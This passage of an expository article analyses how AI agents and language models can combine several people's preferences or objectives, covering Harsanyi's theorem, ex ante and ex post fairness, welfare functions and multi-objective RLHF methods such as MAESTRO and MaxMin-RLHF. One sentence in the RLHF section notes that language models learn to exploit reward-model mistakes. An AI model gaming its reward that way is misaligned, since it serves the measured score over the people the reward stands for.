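- Each person's preferences between risky options satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each person maximises expected utility.
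- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms. "Society" here means whoever ranks the options on everyone's behalf, which could be an agent.
- If every person is indifferent between two options, society is too.

It follows that society's value for any option is a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, plus a constant. The idea of the proof is short:

1. By the third assumption, society's value for an option depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Two options with the same list have the same value.
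2. If a coin decides between two options, each person's expected utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two options.
3. Society also maximises expected utility, so its value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for the two options.
4. The same holds for every other probability. A function that always turns mixtures into mixtures in this way can't curve, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

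The weights need not be positive. Pitis keeps the third assumption weak so that society can, for example, want the opposite of what a sociopath wants when nobody else cares. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, it can choose nonnegative weights.

The theorem supports weighted sums of people's utilities, but not weighted sums of shared objectives. For the two passengers who want balance between speed and comfort, the sum of their utilities is 8 for C and 0 for A and B, and no weighted sum of speed and comfort ranks the routes that way.

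Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. Doubling all of one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves society's ranking unchanged, so someone has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to justify average utility as the target for language models, although standard training can miss that target.

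Now suppose that the numbers for the three routes are the utilities of two people. Society wants the smaller utility to be large, and can apply this rule to expected utilities (SER) or to each final outcome (ESR):

| Society's rule | Always A | Coin toss between A and B | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smaller expected utility (SER) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected smaller utility (ESR) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

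Under ESR, society overrules a unanimous preference by picking C, since both people expect 5 from the coin toss and only 4 from C. Under SER, society respects that preference but violates independence, because it values a coin toss between two equally bad options above either of them. Only the sum avoids both problems.

### Judging before or after the coin lands

Economists call the SER approach *ex ante*, because it judges people's prospects before the outcome is known, and the ESR approach *ex post*, because it judges the results. With shared objectives, the average can also be taken before or after combining people's utilities. If Gᵢ is person i's utility for one run and W combines these utilities, society can use W(E[G₁], E[G₂]) or E[W(G₁, G₂)], but it must first know whether each person cares about single runs. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that they do, since each person maximises expected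 utility.

Peter Diamond objected to the theorem in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one can have. The sum of utilities is the same whether an official gives it to Ann or tosses a coin, but the coin toss seems fairer because it gives Bob a chance. Diamond concluded that society's preferences need not satisfy independence. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for others should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs, so they can't exempt themselves from independence.

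Another reply, from John Broome, is to include fairness in the utilities. If being denied a chance lowers Bob's utility by 1, giving Ann the prize outright yields (10, −1), which sums to 9, while the coin toss still yields a sum of 10. The coin toss then has the higher sum, and preferring it doesn't violate independence. An agent's reward therefore has to reflect how it made the decision as well as what it did.

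The ex ante approach can also keep the agent from ever deciding. Suppose the agent tosses the coin and it selects A. The smaller expected utility is now 0 if the agent goes ahead with A and 5 if it tosses again, so it tosses again, and the same happens after every toss. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) cites a reply by Epstein and Segal, who let the decision depend on the past, so that an agent that remembers the first toss can accept its result.

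Fleurbaey argues for judging final outcomes. His argument uses an adviser who shares society's values and already knows how the coin will land. If society wants the smaller utility to be large, the adviser will recommend C either way, because C is better than both (10, 0) and (0, 10). Society doesn't know how the coin will land, but it knows what the adviser would recommend, so it should choose C. The two people agree on the coin toss only because neither knows who will lose; if they knew, the loser would prefer C.

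He gives a larger example, a change in climate that will benefit either the extreme latitudes or the low ones and harm the others. In both cases, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than before. But if everyone has a good enough chance of gaining, nobody's expected utility falls, so the change counts as harmless under an ex ante rule.

But ex post rules can go against people's preferences for no good reason. Suppose two people will share the same fate, and can have either a sure utility of 5 each or an even chance of 11 each or 0 each. No inequality can arise, and both prefer the gamble because its expected utility is 5.5 each. A rule that adds the square roots of their utilities and then averages over outcomes gives 4.47 for the sure option and 3.32 for the gamble, so it selects the sure option.

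Fleurbaey's solution is to average the "equally distributed equivalent" of each outcome. This is the utility that would be just as good for society if everyone had it. With square roots, it is

((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)².

When both people have the same utility, the equivalent is that utility, so the gamble scores 5.5, more than the sure 5. When their utilities differ, the equivalent is lower than the average. The coin toss between A and B scores 2.5, so society still chooses C. An earlier draft by Fleurbaey gives the smallest utility as another example of an equivalent, so applying the minimum under ESR belongs to the same family.

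He proves that society has to rank options in this way if it accepts three conditions:

- If one option leads to a better outcome than another whatever happens, society prefers it.
- Society respects unanimous preferences when a risk can't create inequality.
- Society respects unanimous preferences when there is no risk.

The first condition lets society replace each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. The choice then involves risk but no inequality, so the second condition requires society to choose the option with the higher expected utility.

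A drawback of this approach is that people whom the decision doesn't affect can change the result. Suppose two people choose between a sure utility of 4 each and an even chance of 10 each or 0 each. If society maximizes the expected minimum utility, it chooses the gamble, which is worth 5 against 4. Now add someone who has a utility of 3 in every case, such as a person who has already died. The sure option is then worth 3 and the gamble 1.5, so society chooses the sure option. If society maximized the expected sum of utilities instead, the third person would not affect the choice.

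Fleurbaey's argument for C seems strongest for a choice made only once. If the agent tosses the coin every day and utilities add up over time, the final outcome is each person's total. The coin toss then beats C from 16 days onwards, even under ESR, as the earlier calculation for averages over many days showed. Alternating between A and B is even better.

### Comparing four welfare functions

Even without risk, welfare functions can disagree. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two that lie between the sum and the minimum. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of n people's utilities, (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n). The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

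w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility. Equal weights would turn it into the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility would turn it into the minimum.

The table compares four policies for three people, with Gini weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Policy | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
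| 1 | (24, 3, 1) | 28 | 1 | 4.16 | 6.2 |
| 2 | (16, 8, 2) | 26 | 2 | 6.35 | 6.6 |
| 3 | (12, 5, 5) | 22 | 5 | 6.69 | 6.4 |
| 4 | (6, 6, 6) | 18 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.0 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal, but the best one depends on the welfare function. Policy 1 is best under the sum, policy 2 under the generalised Gini function, policy 3 under Nash welfare and policy 4 under the minimum.

An advantage of Nash welfare is that its choice of policy doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. If the third person reports all their utilities on a scale ten times larger, Nash welfare still picks policy 3, while the sum switches from policy 1 to policy 4. People who exaggerate in this way can therefore change the policy the sum picks, but not the one Nash welfare picks.

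But Nash welfare depends on where zero is. Adding 5 to every utility in the table changes the policy that maximizes it from policy 3 to policy 2, but doesn't change which policies maximize the other three functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms fix neither the units nor the zero point, so designers have to justify at least one of them in some other way, for instance by setting zero at the utility each person would have without the agent.

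### Learning fair policies

Designers may not know in advance how much extra weight to give the worst-off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) therefore trains one network for many sets of Gini weights. It adapts envelope Q-learning by replacing the weighted sum with the generalised Gini function. A second version adds accrued reward to the state so that the agent can help whoever has received too little so far, and a third also randomises its actions.

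They tested their methods on managing two endangered species (sea otters and the abalones they eat), gathering three kinds of resources and advertising seven products. On all three tasks, these methods achieved higher Gini welfare than envelope Q-learning and two other methods. The randomising version also had the highest hypervolume on each task, though its lead on two of them was small compared with the variation between runs.

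The higher Gini scores are not surprising, because only the new methods were trained for them. The tests also measure balance between objectives, which isn't always the same as fairness to people. An agent that collects more gold than stones, for example, treats nobody unfairly. When Siddique and colleagues tried weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the two species, they treated the unbalanced populations as a flaw of envelope Q-learning. But a user who cares nine times as much about one species might want that imbalance.

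Siddique and colleagues also state that a convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare, but this is false for deterministic policies. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, C has a welfare of 4 and A and B each have 2, but the convex coverage set contains only A and B. In their proof, they fix the order of the people from worst-off to best-off and find the best policy for that order, but the new policy may change the order. The statement holds if the agent may randomise and the set includes every policy that ties for best under some weights. The coin toss between A and B then belongs to the set and has a welfare of 5.

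People don't always have to share a policy. If the first person can have A and the second B, both get 10 and there is nothing to trade off. But separate policies for everyone may be impractical. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered exoskeletons. These count as medical devices in the United States and need safety checks that would be hard to repeat for every user's policy. Each user also provides too little feedback to train a policy well.

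Their method, PREC, learns a few representative rewards from many users, who label short stretches of a robot's movement as good or bad:

1. Train a network to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This uses everyone's recordings but no labels.
2. Set up a small number of reward models on top of this network.
3. Assign each user to the reward model that best explains their labels.
4. Retrain each reward model on the labels of its own users, and give other users' labels a small weight so that a model with few users doesn't overfit.
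5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then train one policy for each reward model.

In tests on four simulated robots, 30 simulated users each labelled 50 or 100 stretches of movement. Kim and colleagues measured average utility across all users, average utility among the worst-off 30%, and Nash welfare. With three or five reward models, PREC did better on all three measures than methods that trained a single policy or adapted to each user separately. This mostly remained true when the researchers introduced errors into 16% or 28% of the labels. With much more feedback from each user, individual policies would probably do as well as PREC.

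PREC doesn't guarantee a good result for minorities. On a simulated four-legged robot, average utility was 0.47, but the worst-off 30% of users averaged only 0.17. The method groups users to explain their labels rather than to maximise welfare, so it could fit two reward models to slightly different tastes within a large group and leave a small group without one. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested it with real people or physical robots.

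### When people have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies what happens when they don't. Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

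They could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each of them a utility of 20. But they would both prefer to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each sees a 90% chance of getting the cake, for an expected utility of 27.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch proves that the weights must change instead. If Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave in advance to the robot's observations o, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses its next action to maximise

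w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] is person i's expected utility according to their own beliefs.

This is because each person judges the policy before the robot has seen anything. At that point, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights. Alice's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by her probabilities, and Bob's is weighted by his, so what the robot does after seeing red counts for 0.9 in Alice's average and 0.1 in Bob's. If they start with equal weights, giving Alice the cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3 (omitting a common factor of ½).

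*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that an ordinary planning method can find such a policy. The designers add a fixed hidden variable to the planning problem, which determines whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utility are the correct ones. The robot updates its probabilities for the two cases by Bayes' rule, and these probabilities are the changing weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

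Over time, the shift can become extreme. Suppose Alice thinks each cake in a long series will look red with probability 0.6, and Bob thinks the probability is 0.4. Once the robot has seen ten more red cakes than green ones, Alice's weight is about 58 times Bob's. She then has more influence over everything else the robot does for them, even though being right about colours doesn't make her interests more important.

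A more basic objection is that Alice and Bob can't both be right. Their expected utilities add up to 54, but no division of the cake has a total utility above 40. If the cake actually looks red half the time, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, less than the 20 they would each get by splitting the cake. Pitis argues that the bargain is bad whenever the agent has better information than the people it serves, and that those people should try to agree on the probabilities first. As with the coin toss between A and B, people may all agree beforehand only because of what they don't know.

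Critch's result assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so a robot that refuses the bet rejects something both want. Critch is also concerned with cases such as two countries that might otherwise build competing AI systems, where a deal that looks good to both sides has value in itself. But he acknowledges that the theorem doesn't identify which deals are fair, since a policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal. People may also have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

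### When people discount the future differently

People can also agree on the facts but differ in patience, and then a fixed weighted sum can lead an agent to act against its own plans. Pitis's example is a person torn between work and play, but the same numbers apply to two people who share a robot. Alice gets 0.5 for each day the robot plays, and her discount factor is 0.5 per day. Bob gets 0.3 for each day it works, and his discount factor is 0.9.

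| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the table will be the same tomorrow, so the robot will play again and put off work. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

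This happens because the weights change. On the first day, the robot multiplies Alice's utility from tomorrow onwards by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.9. On the second day, it goes back to weighting them equally. To keep to its plan, it would have to continue using weights of 0.5 and 0.9. Working would then score 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day would score 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the robot would work.

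Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each person's preferences and society's satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that all of them stick to their plans, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. If people have different discount factors and everyone's preferences count, then no fixed weights work. Instead, each person's weight must be multiplied by their discount factor at every step. The combined reward then depends on the past, but the agent only has to remember one extra number per person.

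This makes the agent consistent, but it gradually takes away the impatient person's influence. After ten days, Bob's weight is about 357 times Alice's. Alice has little objection on the first day, because she hardly cares about the tenth, but when the tenth day comes she would rather see the robot play. If the users change over time, as in a system that serves several generations, the first generation's preferences would determine what happens to all the others.

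Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weights are a mixture of the old ones, updated as above, and the weights people would choose now. The share of the old weights, η, determines how long earlier plans bind the agent. In one simulation, the person gradually comes to prefer playing every ten days. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the standards of the first day. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards, only 3% less. The axioms don't determine η, so someone still has to decide how much influence earlier users should have over later ones.

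## What happens when language models are trained on several objectives?

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words) and whose state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. After initial training, developers usually adjust the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. When there are several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each has its own reward model. These two objectives conflict when, for example, someone asks how to make a bomb.

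Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, r(y) the vector of rewards for that answer, and w the weights. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y) w·r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

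where both sums run over all possible answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀.

### An exact solution for any weights

This problem has a formula for its solution, which Gans (2026) gives in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers. The derivation is short:

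1. Taking logarithms in the formula gives w·r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
2. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimum.

The solution also varies smoothly with the weights. The average reward on objective i changes with the weight on objective j at a rate of Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/β, so a weaker penalty (smaller β) makes the model more sensitive to the weights.

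Suppose the three routes are three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the two rewards are weighted equally. If the starting model writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, then with a penalty strength of β = 1 the trained model still writes C about 95% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes C only about 0.2% of the time and otherwise splits evenly between A and B. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model at a compromise that maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards alone would never select.

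### Do fixed weights miss part of the front?

Under the objective above, every Pareto-optimal trade-off between the rewards and closeness to the starting model is optimal for some fixed weights and penalty. This is because average rewards are linear in the probabilities of the answers and the penalty is convex, so the Pareto front has no non-convex parts. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. (This is a different group from Lu, Herman and Yu, who proved the convexity theorem for stochastic policies.) Their statement is true of any front that has such parts, but this objective doesn't produce them.

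Lu and colleagues also argue, correctly, that the rewards depend on a network's parameters in a non-convex way, but this doesn't make the front non-convex. Suppose a network with one parameter θ picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and B otherwise. Its average rewards are curved functions of θ, but they trace a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

A real network may still be unable to represent some mixtures of answers, and its training may stop before it reaches the best policy. Representing mixtures is probably less of a problem for language models than for an agent without memory. A language model sees what it has already written, so it can make a random choice in its first few words and follow that choice in the rest of the answer.

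Lu and colleagues propose two ways to change the weights during training. The first keeps the user's weights but multiplies every reward by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model added to the front. Progress thus makes the next update larger. With GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, and weights that favour accuracy, this raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 tokens to 619. But GRPO in its standard form rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which cancels any common factor, so these gains may be due to chance.

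The second method needs no weights from the user. It raises an objective's weight if improving that objective also helps the others, or if there still seems to be a lot to learn about it. In the experiments, the weight on brevity quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight removed from brevity went to accuracy. The table compares this method with fixed equal weights on an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives accuracy, answer length in tokens and a clarity score. The second experiment dropped the drift penalty and used a different learning-rate schedule.

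| Algorithm | Fixed weights, first experiment | Fixed weights, second experiment | Changing weights, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.2%, 687, 0.935 | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 79.8%, 872, 0.994 | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 720, 0.940 | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

In the second experiment, changing the weights was at least as good as keeping them fixed on every measure. This is evidence of a training problem, not of a dent in the front. A policy that beats another on every objective also has a higher weighted sum for any positive weights, so the runs with fixed weights had failed to maximise their own objective. The first experiment also suggests a training problem. With REINFORCE, the change in training settings made answers 464 tokens longer under the same fixed weights, while changing the weights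 shortened answers by only 134 tokens.

The second method also reached its best results about six training steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. It helped much less with two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which the objectives conflicted because shorter answers were less accurate.

### A guarantee that stops at stationary points

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to look for an update that improves every objective at once. An older method combines the gradients (the directions in which each objective improves fastest) into the shortest possible weighted average. If this average isn't zero, a small step along it improves all the objectives. The amount of computation grows with the number of parameters, so the method is impractical for models with billions of them.

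*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) replaces the gradients with each action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than usual. Its method, PAMA, sets negative advantages to zero and chooses the weights that minimize the weighted average of the advantages. This puts all the weight on the objective with the smallest advantage. If a token has advantages of 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, the result is min(3, 0) = 0, so the token has no effect on training. With advantages of 3 and 1, it counts as 1.

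He and Maghsudi prove that, under smoothness assumptions, PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves every objective to first order. Every Pareto-optimal policy that a network reaches at ordinary parameter values is stationary, but a stationary policy need not be Pareto-optimal. For example, if a network picks C almost every time, a small change in its parameters hardly changes its choices. The network is therefore almost stationary, even though a coin toss between A and B dominates C.

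In the original experiments, with models of 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA did better than fixed weights. For example, the smallest model learned to write film reviews that were both longer and more positive. PAMA did badly when Lu and colleagues tested it on mathematics. The model they trained using PAMA with GRPO reached 36% accuracy and wrote answers of more than 1,900 tokens. Lu and colleagues had to write their own version of PAMA because the original code wasn't public, so the poor results may not be due to the method itself.

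### One model for many trade-offs

None of these methods lets a user choose a new trade-off after training. Training a separate model for each set of weights on the objectives would allow this, but it would take a great deal of compute. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed a method that takes less, which is to train one model per objective from the same starting point and then average their parameters. For a user who gives two objectives weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter is 0.7 times the first model's value plus 0.3 times the second's.

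The exact solution implies that if π₁ and π₂ are optimal for the two objectives separately, then π₁(y)^w π₂(y)^(1−w), rescaled to sum to 1, is optimal for weights w and 1 − w. Averaging the models' parameters has the same effect only if the log probabilities change roughly in proportion to the parameters, which is most plausible while both models stay close to their common starting point.

Later methods either changed what they combined or used a single model. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) describe several of them in *Which Preferences to Train On?* Multi-Objective Decoding mixes the models' predictions for each next token, which requires running every model at every step. This is closer to the formula but still an approximation, because the formula applies to whole answers. Bone Soups trains its models on unequal mixtures of the objectives, such as 70% and 30%, before merging them. Rewards-in-Context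 uses a single model and puts target scores in the prompt. Panacea also trains one model, but builds the objectives' weights into the network.

Lee and colleagues argue that methods like Panacea practise on the wrong preferences, because they fix in advance how often each set of weights appears in training. Their own method, MAESTRO, is a preference-conditioned policy with the weights written into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It adjusts the distribution of weights as training proceeds:

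1. Draw weights for 8 prompts, let the model answer, and score the answers.
2. Shift the distribution towards the weights that got low scores. For this step only, replace each reward with a smoothed rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate.
3. Draw weights from the new distribution for 64 prompts, and train the model on the weighted sums of its rewards.

The distribution is a Dirichlet, which can favour equal weights, extreme weights or one objective. In one example, the trained model receives the question "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" It lists animals when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about laws and licences when the weights are equal, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

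The table shows the training cost for harmlessness and helpfulness with LLaMA-2-7B, an older and fairly small model:

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set of weights | 11 | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1, with extra parameters for each objective | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

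Some of the saving comes from training MAESTRO in a single pass, whereas Rewards-in-Context and Panacea use extra stages or passes. Over five random seeds, MAESTRO also had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives, although its front on humour and helpfulness was comparable to Bone Soups'. It matched or beat the eleven separate models, which is further evidence that training a model for fixed weights often fails to reach the optimum.

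MAESTRO matched or beat three fixed distributions of weights on both pairs of objectives, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness. Of the three, the distribution that favoured roughly equal weights was the best on the first pair but the worst on the second. When Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair and changed only the prompt to name the other, its answers covered four to five times as wide a range as the untrained model's. This suggests that the model had learned to follow stated weights in general.

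However, MAESTRO can waste training on preferences for which no policy could do better, as could the rival to SFOLS that always trained for the worst-served user. In the three-route example, it would keep training on equal weights, for which the best possible score is 5. It also trains only on weighted sums, so the "worst-served" preference is always a set of weights, and it never trains for a user who wants balance within each answer.

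### Training for balance

For such a user, a developer can replace w·r(y) in the exact solution with any utility u(r(y)). The derivation still holds because the rewards arrive once the answer is complete. This replacement gives the ESR criterion, with each answer as one run. The trained model picks C about 96% of the time if utility is the smaller of the two rewards, the starting model favours no route, and β is 1.

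Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model with a non-linear utility of this kind in *GTAlign*. They maximise √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. U combines answer quality with penalties for length and slow reasoning. L combines answer quality, length and a score for how well the model works through a table of payoffs before it answers. Zhu and colleagues prefer the geometric mean to a sum because it falls to zero if either U or L does and rewards improving the weaker of the two.

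On four kinds of tasks, including mathematics and safety, the method raised this combined score by 7.2% and answer quality by 4.9% over the comparison methods. The first gain is unsurprising because the method trained for that score. The 11.3% rise in user satisfaction in another study is better evidence. But L measures what the designers want from an answer, so the experiment tests how well the method balances objectives, not whether it treats two parties fairly.

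*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward for each group of people and maximises the lowest group average, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This non-linear objective uses scalarised expected returns (SER), because it takes the minimum after averaging each group's rewards. The best policy can therefore be to choose randomly between answers.

The optimum for the lowest group average is also the ordinary RLHF optimum for some fixed weights. The lowest group average equals the smallest weighted average of the group rewards over all possible weights. Because the objective is concave in the model's probabilities and linear in the weights, a minimax theorem implies that there is a worst set of weights, and that the best model for those weights is also the best model for the lowest group average. If the two groups' rewards are those of the three routes and the starting model treats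 A and B alike, these weights are equal. A weighted sum is therefore enough if the developer can find the right weights.

Taking the minimum also requires a common zero point, which comparisons between answers don't provide. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set zero at what each person would get if the model chose between answers at random. They maximise total utility subject to a minimum for each person, and prove that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. When the minimum is set as high as everyone can reach at once, this becomes the max-min rule.

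### What a pooled reward does when people disagree

Ordinary RLHF doesn't ask who made each comparison. It pools everyone's answers and fits one reward with the Bradley–Terry model, as if a single person had given them all. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl compare answers X and Y:

| Person | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 88.1% |
| Bob | 2 | 0 | 88.1% |
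| Carl | 0 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Together | 4 (total) | 10 (total) | 58.7% (average) |

The pooled reward for X is log(0.587/0.413) ≈ 0.35 higher than for Y, although Y has a much higher total utility. If the starting model favours neither answer and β is 0.1, the trained model writes X about 97% of the time. Raising Carl's utility for Y to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because Carl already chooses Y nearly every time.

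*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that, with more than two answers, pooling preferences follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it wins against the others. This happens because, when all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards reproduce each answer's overall share of wins, and an answer with a higher reward always has a higher share.

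Under this rule, the other answers in the data can change how X and Y are ranked. Suppose people make no errors and the data also include two answers, Z₁ and Z₂, that everyone likes less than Y. Ann and Bob rank them below Y, and Carl ranks them between Y and X. X now wins two thirds of its comparisons. Y wins only a third of its comparisons with X but all of those with Z₁ and Z₂, for an average of 78%. Everyone's preference between X and Y is the same as before, but the pooled reward now ranks Y above X.

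Aouad and colleagues calculated how much each person influences the pooled result. If utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, pooling multiplies each person's preferences by the average of p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of choosing the first answer. The multiplier is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure. As preferences get stronger, the smaller multiplier applies to larger numbers, so a person's influence levels off. Someone with preferences ten times as strong as a typical person's may have about twice the influence. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the people with the strongest preferences have no influence in the limit.

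Their alternative, the sign estimator, finds the reward that matches as many individual choices as possible, however large the differences in reward. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the estimator recovers the right ranking. In a test with simulated people based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the true average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But it doesn't help Carl, whose preferences make the group asymmetric. X wins a majority of the comparisons, so the sign estimator chooses it too. Without further assumptions, no method can recover total utility from pooled choices, because a utility of 10 and one of 1,000 lead to nearly the same choices.

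Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the same rule differently. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that training and use have the same mix of questions, and that the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the pooled reward implies. Under these assumptions, the model serves everyone exactly as well as if it drew a random labeller for each question and answered as that person would. In the example, the model writes X 58.7% of the time.

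They also compare the condition for a good fit with the condition for the highest total utility. Giving slightly more weight to Ann's or Bob's answers changes total utility at a rate of −1.76, while for Carl's the rate is +3.52. Ordinary RLHF guarantees only that these rates average to zero, as they do here. If the weights gave the highest total utility, each rate would be zero, because otherwise a small change in the weights would raise the total.

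Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices to estimate how much total utility the random-labeller rule loses if everyone chooses without error. The loss was 15.7% for allocating kidneys, 26.0% for language-model answers, 31.0% for distributing donated food and 41.8% for dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

Ignoring the strength of preferences also has the advantage that nobody can gain by lying if people always choose the answer they prefer, because even an extreme preference counts as one vote. When choices are noisy, people can gain by exaggerating. If Ann always chose X instead of choosing it 88.1% of the time, the model's chance of writing X would rise from 58.7% to 62.7%. A rule that gave Carl's stronger preference its full weight would need some other protection against people who exaggerate how much they care.

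### Keeping preferences out of training

Gans argues that developers should often leave preferences out of the trained model and apply them afterwards. For example, they can have the starting model write many answers and use the reward models to pick the best one for each user. Suppose the starting model writes the three routes equally often, and RLHF with β = 1 trains it for a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The trained model then writes A about 99% of the time. A later user with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gets a utility of about 1 from it, but would get 9 by choosing from the starting model's answers. Gans proves that such a loss always occurs if the penalty is weak enough and the two users have different favourite answers.

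Choosing afterwards also works for non-linear utilities. A user who wants balance within each answer can pick C from the same set without retraining. For balance across many answers, the selection rule has to randomise or keep a record of earlier choices.

The proof compares RLHF with an ideal selector that can find the best answer however rare it is. A real selector has to generate that answer first. If the starting model writes B only 1% of the time, it needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of producing B at least once. RLHF does this search once, during training, and Gans accepts that RLHF is the better choice when the objective is stable, the reward is accurate and there is little time to generate alternatives. The proof also assumes that training fixes one set of weights, so it doesn't rule out a preference-conditioned model such as MAESTRO, which can respond to the second user's weights.

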